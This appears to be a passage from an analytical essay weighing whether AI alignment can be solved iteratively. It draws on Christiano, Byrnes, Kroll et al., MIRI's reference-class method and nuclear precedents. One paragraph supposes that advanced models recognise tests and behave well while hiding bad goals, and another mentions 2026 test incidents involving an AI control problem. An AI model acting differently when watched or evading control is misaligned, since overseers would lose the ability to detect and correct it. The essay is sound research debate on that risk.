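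Christiano (2022) takes a position between the two camps in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot before then by studying small-scale versions of the failures they fear. However, he points out that nothing forces developers to finish this work before they build AGI. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. On this view, labs could do good enough research and still fail because they build AGI before the research is finished.

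### Whether warnings will be visible

Both sides accept that an AI could become too powerful for anyone to correct. Their disagreement is about how many dangerous flaws people will find and fix before that point. Suppose a flaw shows itself in a mild form with probability v, and that developers then fix it properly with probability f. The chance that the flaw survives until it can do irreversible harm is

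P(flaw survives) = 1 − v × f

If developers see 90% of flaws and fix 90% of the ones they see, about 19% of all flaws remain. If they see only 50%, 55% remain, even though they are just as good at fixing the flaws they see.

Pessimists have specific reasons to think v will fall. Developers commonly train models by rewarding answers that people approve of. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that this rewards good behavior but also mistakes that people overlook, so the problems that remain are the hardest to see. This can happen even with weak models. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K.'s point-by-point reply to Barnett and colleagues, adds that advanced models probably know when they are being tested. A model with bad goals has no reason to attempt a takeover that it expects to fail, so it would behave well today whether its goals were good or bad.

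Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning makes the pessimists' theory impossible to refute. They compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The objection has some force, since a theory that fits every result can't gain support from any of them. But the analogy assumes that we know as much about AI as we do about coworkers, and we know from long experience that very few people are poisoners.

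Byrnes argues that gradual progress doesn't help if the dangerous situation differs in kind from the tests. Someone worried that a bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains little by exploding one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. This is right if physicists learn only that the world survived each test. If they also measured how quickly the heated air cooled, they could learn a great deal from the smaller bombs about the safety margin for a larger one. Similarly, small steps in AI are useful to the extent that developers can measure how close a model is to behaving dangerously.

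The 2026 test incidents offer evidence for both sides. A milder control problem did come first, and Anthropic responded by cutting its evaluations off from the internet. But some problems went unnoticed for months, even though the systems were not trying to hide them. Research competence could raise v, if researchers find better ways to see inside models. It also helps with part of f, because it gives developers more ways to fix the problems they find. It helps less with the rest of f, which depends on whether a company will delay a profitable product until the fix works.

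### The case for ordinary safety science

In *Unsafe at any AUC* ("AUC" is a common measure of benchmark performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) disagree with both camps about what needs attention. They reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety from scratch. One of the main findings from decades of research on industrial disasters is that safety belongs to a whole system, including its staff, incentives and regulators.

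Kroll and colleagues identify six recurring faults: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators. At Chernobyl, operators delayed a safety test late into the night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories trying to meet their quotas. At Silicon Valley Bank, risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

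In both cases, people had the expertise to recognize the danger. If such faults cause most disasters, research competence is a poor predictor of safe handling, and a better predictor would be whether someone who finds a problem has the power to stop the work. Kroll and colleagues warn that appointing an official critic does little if everyone treats the criticism as a formality. The organization has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

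Their approach is also a partial answer to Byrnes. Safety engineers in this tradition define the losses they want to avoid, look for the conditions that could lead to them, and try to design those conditions out. They can do this without a full specification of what the system should do. A reader of Byrnes's post made the same suggestion, with the example that engineers can protect a device from lightning by making sure it is never outdoors in a storm. This is harder when engineers can't list the dangerous conditions, which may be the case with an AI that invents new methods.

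Kroll and colleagues also reject the framing of existential risk, meaning risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. They object that it concerns hypothetical inventions and distracts from harm caused by real systems, such as a health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. This argument about priorities doesn't show that a loss of control is impossible, and someone using their method could still include it among the losses to avoid. Like Barkett and colleagues, they draw their evidence from organizations that had disasters.

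Copying other industries' routines doesn't guarantee safety either. In a comment on *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, one reader shared Arnold's doubts about applying such routines to AI research. The reader also warned that staff who have to follow expensive procedures that don't fit their work will learn to ignore them, leading to normalization of deviance, but still thought that reporting mistakes without blame was worth adopting. Kroll and colleagues share part of this worry and criticize AI companies for safety rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

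### Choosing a reference class

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) proposed a way to choose historical comparisons before drawing conclusions from them. Sinick and MIRI listed six features of the invention of AGI and asked how many of them each past case shared. In their list, the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it, a good outcome may need difficult global coordination, preparing may take a lot of careful work, policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

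Sinick examined the 2008 financial crisis in some detail but only sketched the case of CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals. The CFC column below applies the same criteria to well-known facts about the phase-out.

| Criterion | 2008 financial crisis | Phase-out of CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Yes, though crises recur | Partly: scientists gave a warning in 1974, but the ozone hole reported in 1985 was a surprise |
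| Little experience | Partly: new in scale, not in kind | Yes |
| Global coordination | Partly: mostly a national problem, with many people responsible | Yes, though few companies made most CFCs |
| Careful work in advance | Sinick could not tell | Partly: industry had to develop substitutes |
| Personal incentives for policy-makers | Partly: reputations were at stake, but some bankers earned bonuses | Partly: thinner ozone raises everyone's risk of skin cancer |
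| Global disaster | Partly: about $13 trillion in losses for Americans alone | Yes, if use had kept growing |

The 2008 financial crisis and the regulation of CFCs suggest opposite conclusions. Before the crisis, officials dismissed Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick, though optimistic, called the crisis "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. Countries agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 13 years after the first warning, and MIRI thought this might be a surprisingly quick solution to a global risk.

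Suppose policy-makers succeed 80% of the time in cases like the ozone layer and 20% of the time in cases like the financial crisis. These figures are invented, because each class here contains one case. If w is the probability that AI belongs with the ozone layer, then

P(success) = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)

Two people can agree on every fact about both cases and still reach estimates 30 percentage points apart. If one sets w at 25% and the other sets it at 75%, they will estimate the chance of success at 35% and 65%, respectively.

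Counting matches on the six criteria won't settle w, because the list omits most of the features that best explain how the CFC problem and the financial crisis turned out. Makers of CFCs could sell substitutes, and anyone could see the damage on a map of the ozone layer. Bankers profited from the risks that caused the crisis, and the warnings were easy to dispute. AI labs are few, as the makers of CFCs were, but they profit from the risky product, as the bankers did, and nobody has a safe substitute to sell, so the financial crisis is the better comparison for their incentives. In addition, MIRI meant its criteria for policy-makers, who don't run the labs.

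It is also hard to decide how high the stakes must be for a past case to count as comparable to AI. MIRI excluded solar storms because even the highest cost estimate, $30 billion a year, was too small, and climate change partly because its harms would fall mainly on poor people rather than on policy-makers. Requiring stakes as high as AI's rules out nearly all of history, while a lower bar lets in many problems that leaders could safely ignore. A forecaster should therefore fix the criteria before looking at outcomes, include dull cases as well as famous ones, and report how dropping one criterion changes the forecast.

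Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) uses a different reference class, grouping fear of AI with earlier predictions that technology or overpopulation would destroy civilization, none of which came true. The danger looks tiny on that basis, but this class could never contain a correct prediction of human extinction because nobody would be alive to record it. Palladium also accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

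*How hard a problem is alignment?* compares problems by the amount of work they took. It estimates that AI safety is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo program, and that researchers have done about 10% to 20% of the work. This gives reason to think the problem can be solved, but not that it will be solved in time, because by the same estimate the field is behind schedule.

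### Precedents for acting early

If AI safety requires people to solve a problem decades ahead and with little feedback, the best comparison would be earlier attempts to do the same. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for such attempts. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how severe and new the threat was. About two-thirds of the total weight went to how early people acted and how little feedback they had.

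None of the cases was a clear example of acting early against a danger and succeeding. The highest score, 7.1, went to efforts against antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming warned of resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, but researchers working on it had feedback throughout. The best case overall, which scored 7.2, came from an earlier investigation and was the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. Hatz reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilárd's efforts, found that they had limited or ambiguous success.

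Feedback was more common than the researchers had expected. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss army planned its mountain defenses by watching other countries' wars. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Feedback may be available for almost any problem, including AI development, or AI may be unusual in lacking it. The search doesn't settle which is right, because the ratings were rough and a case could resemble AI in lead time and severity but differ in the one respect that matters. It does show that neither people who expect success without feedback nor people who say such efforts have often failed have a good example to cite.

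Researchers have compared AI most thoroughly with nuclear technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for governing AI, on topics from the early secrecy of fission research to the regulation of power plants. The works describe many of the same differences between the two technologies. AI is software that is hard to detect or count, private companies lead its development, and governments have not shared a shock like Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, identifies past mistakes to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such mistake was the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it.

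Unlike these uses, a forecast requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. The review covered only works that base recommendations for AI on nuclear history, so the number of such works is not evidence that the analogy predicts well. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years are a single case. Some of the best lessons don't require prediction. For example, Wasil and colleagues borrow from nuclear regulation the rule that developers must show that a risk is below a set limit. A regulator who applies that rule doesn't have to guess from a lab's reputation how careful it will be.
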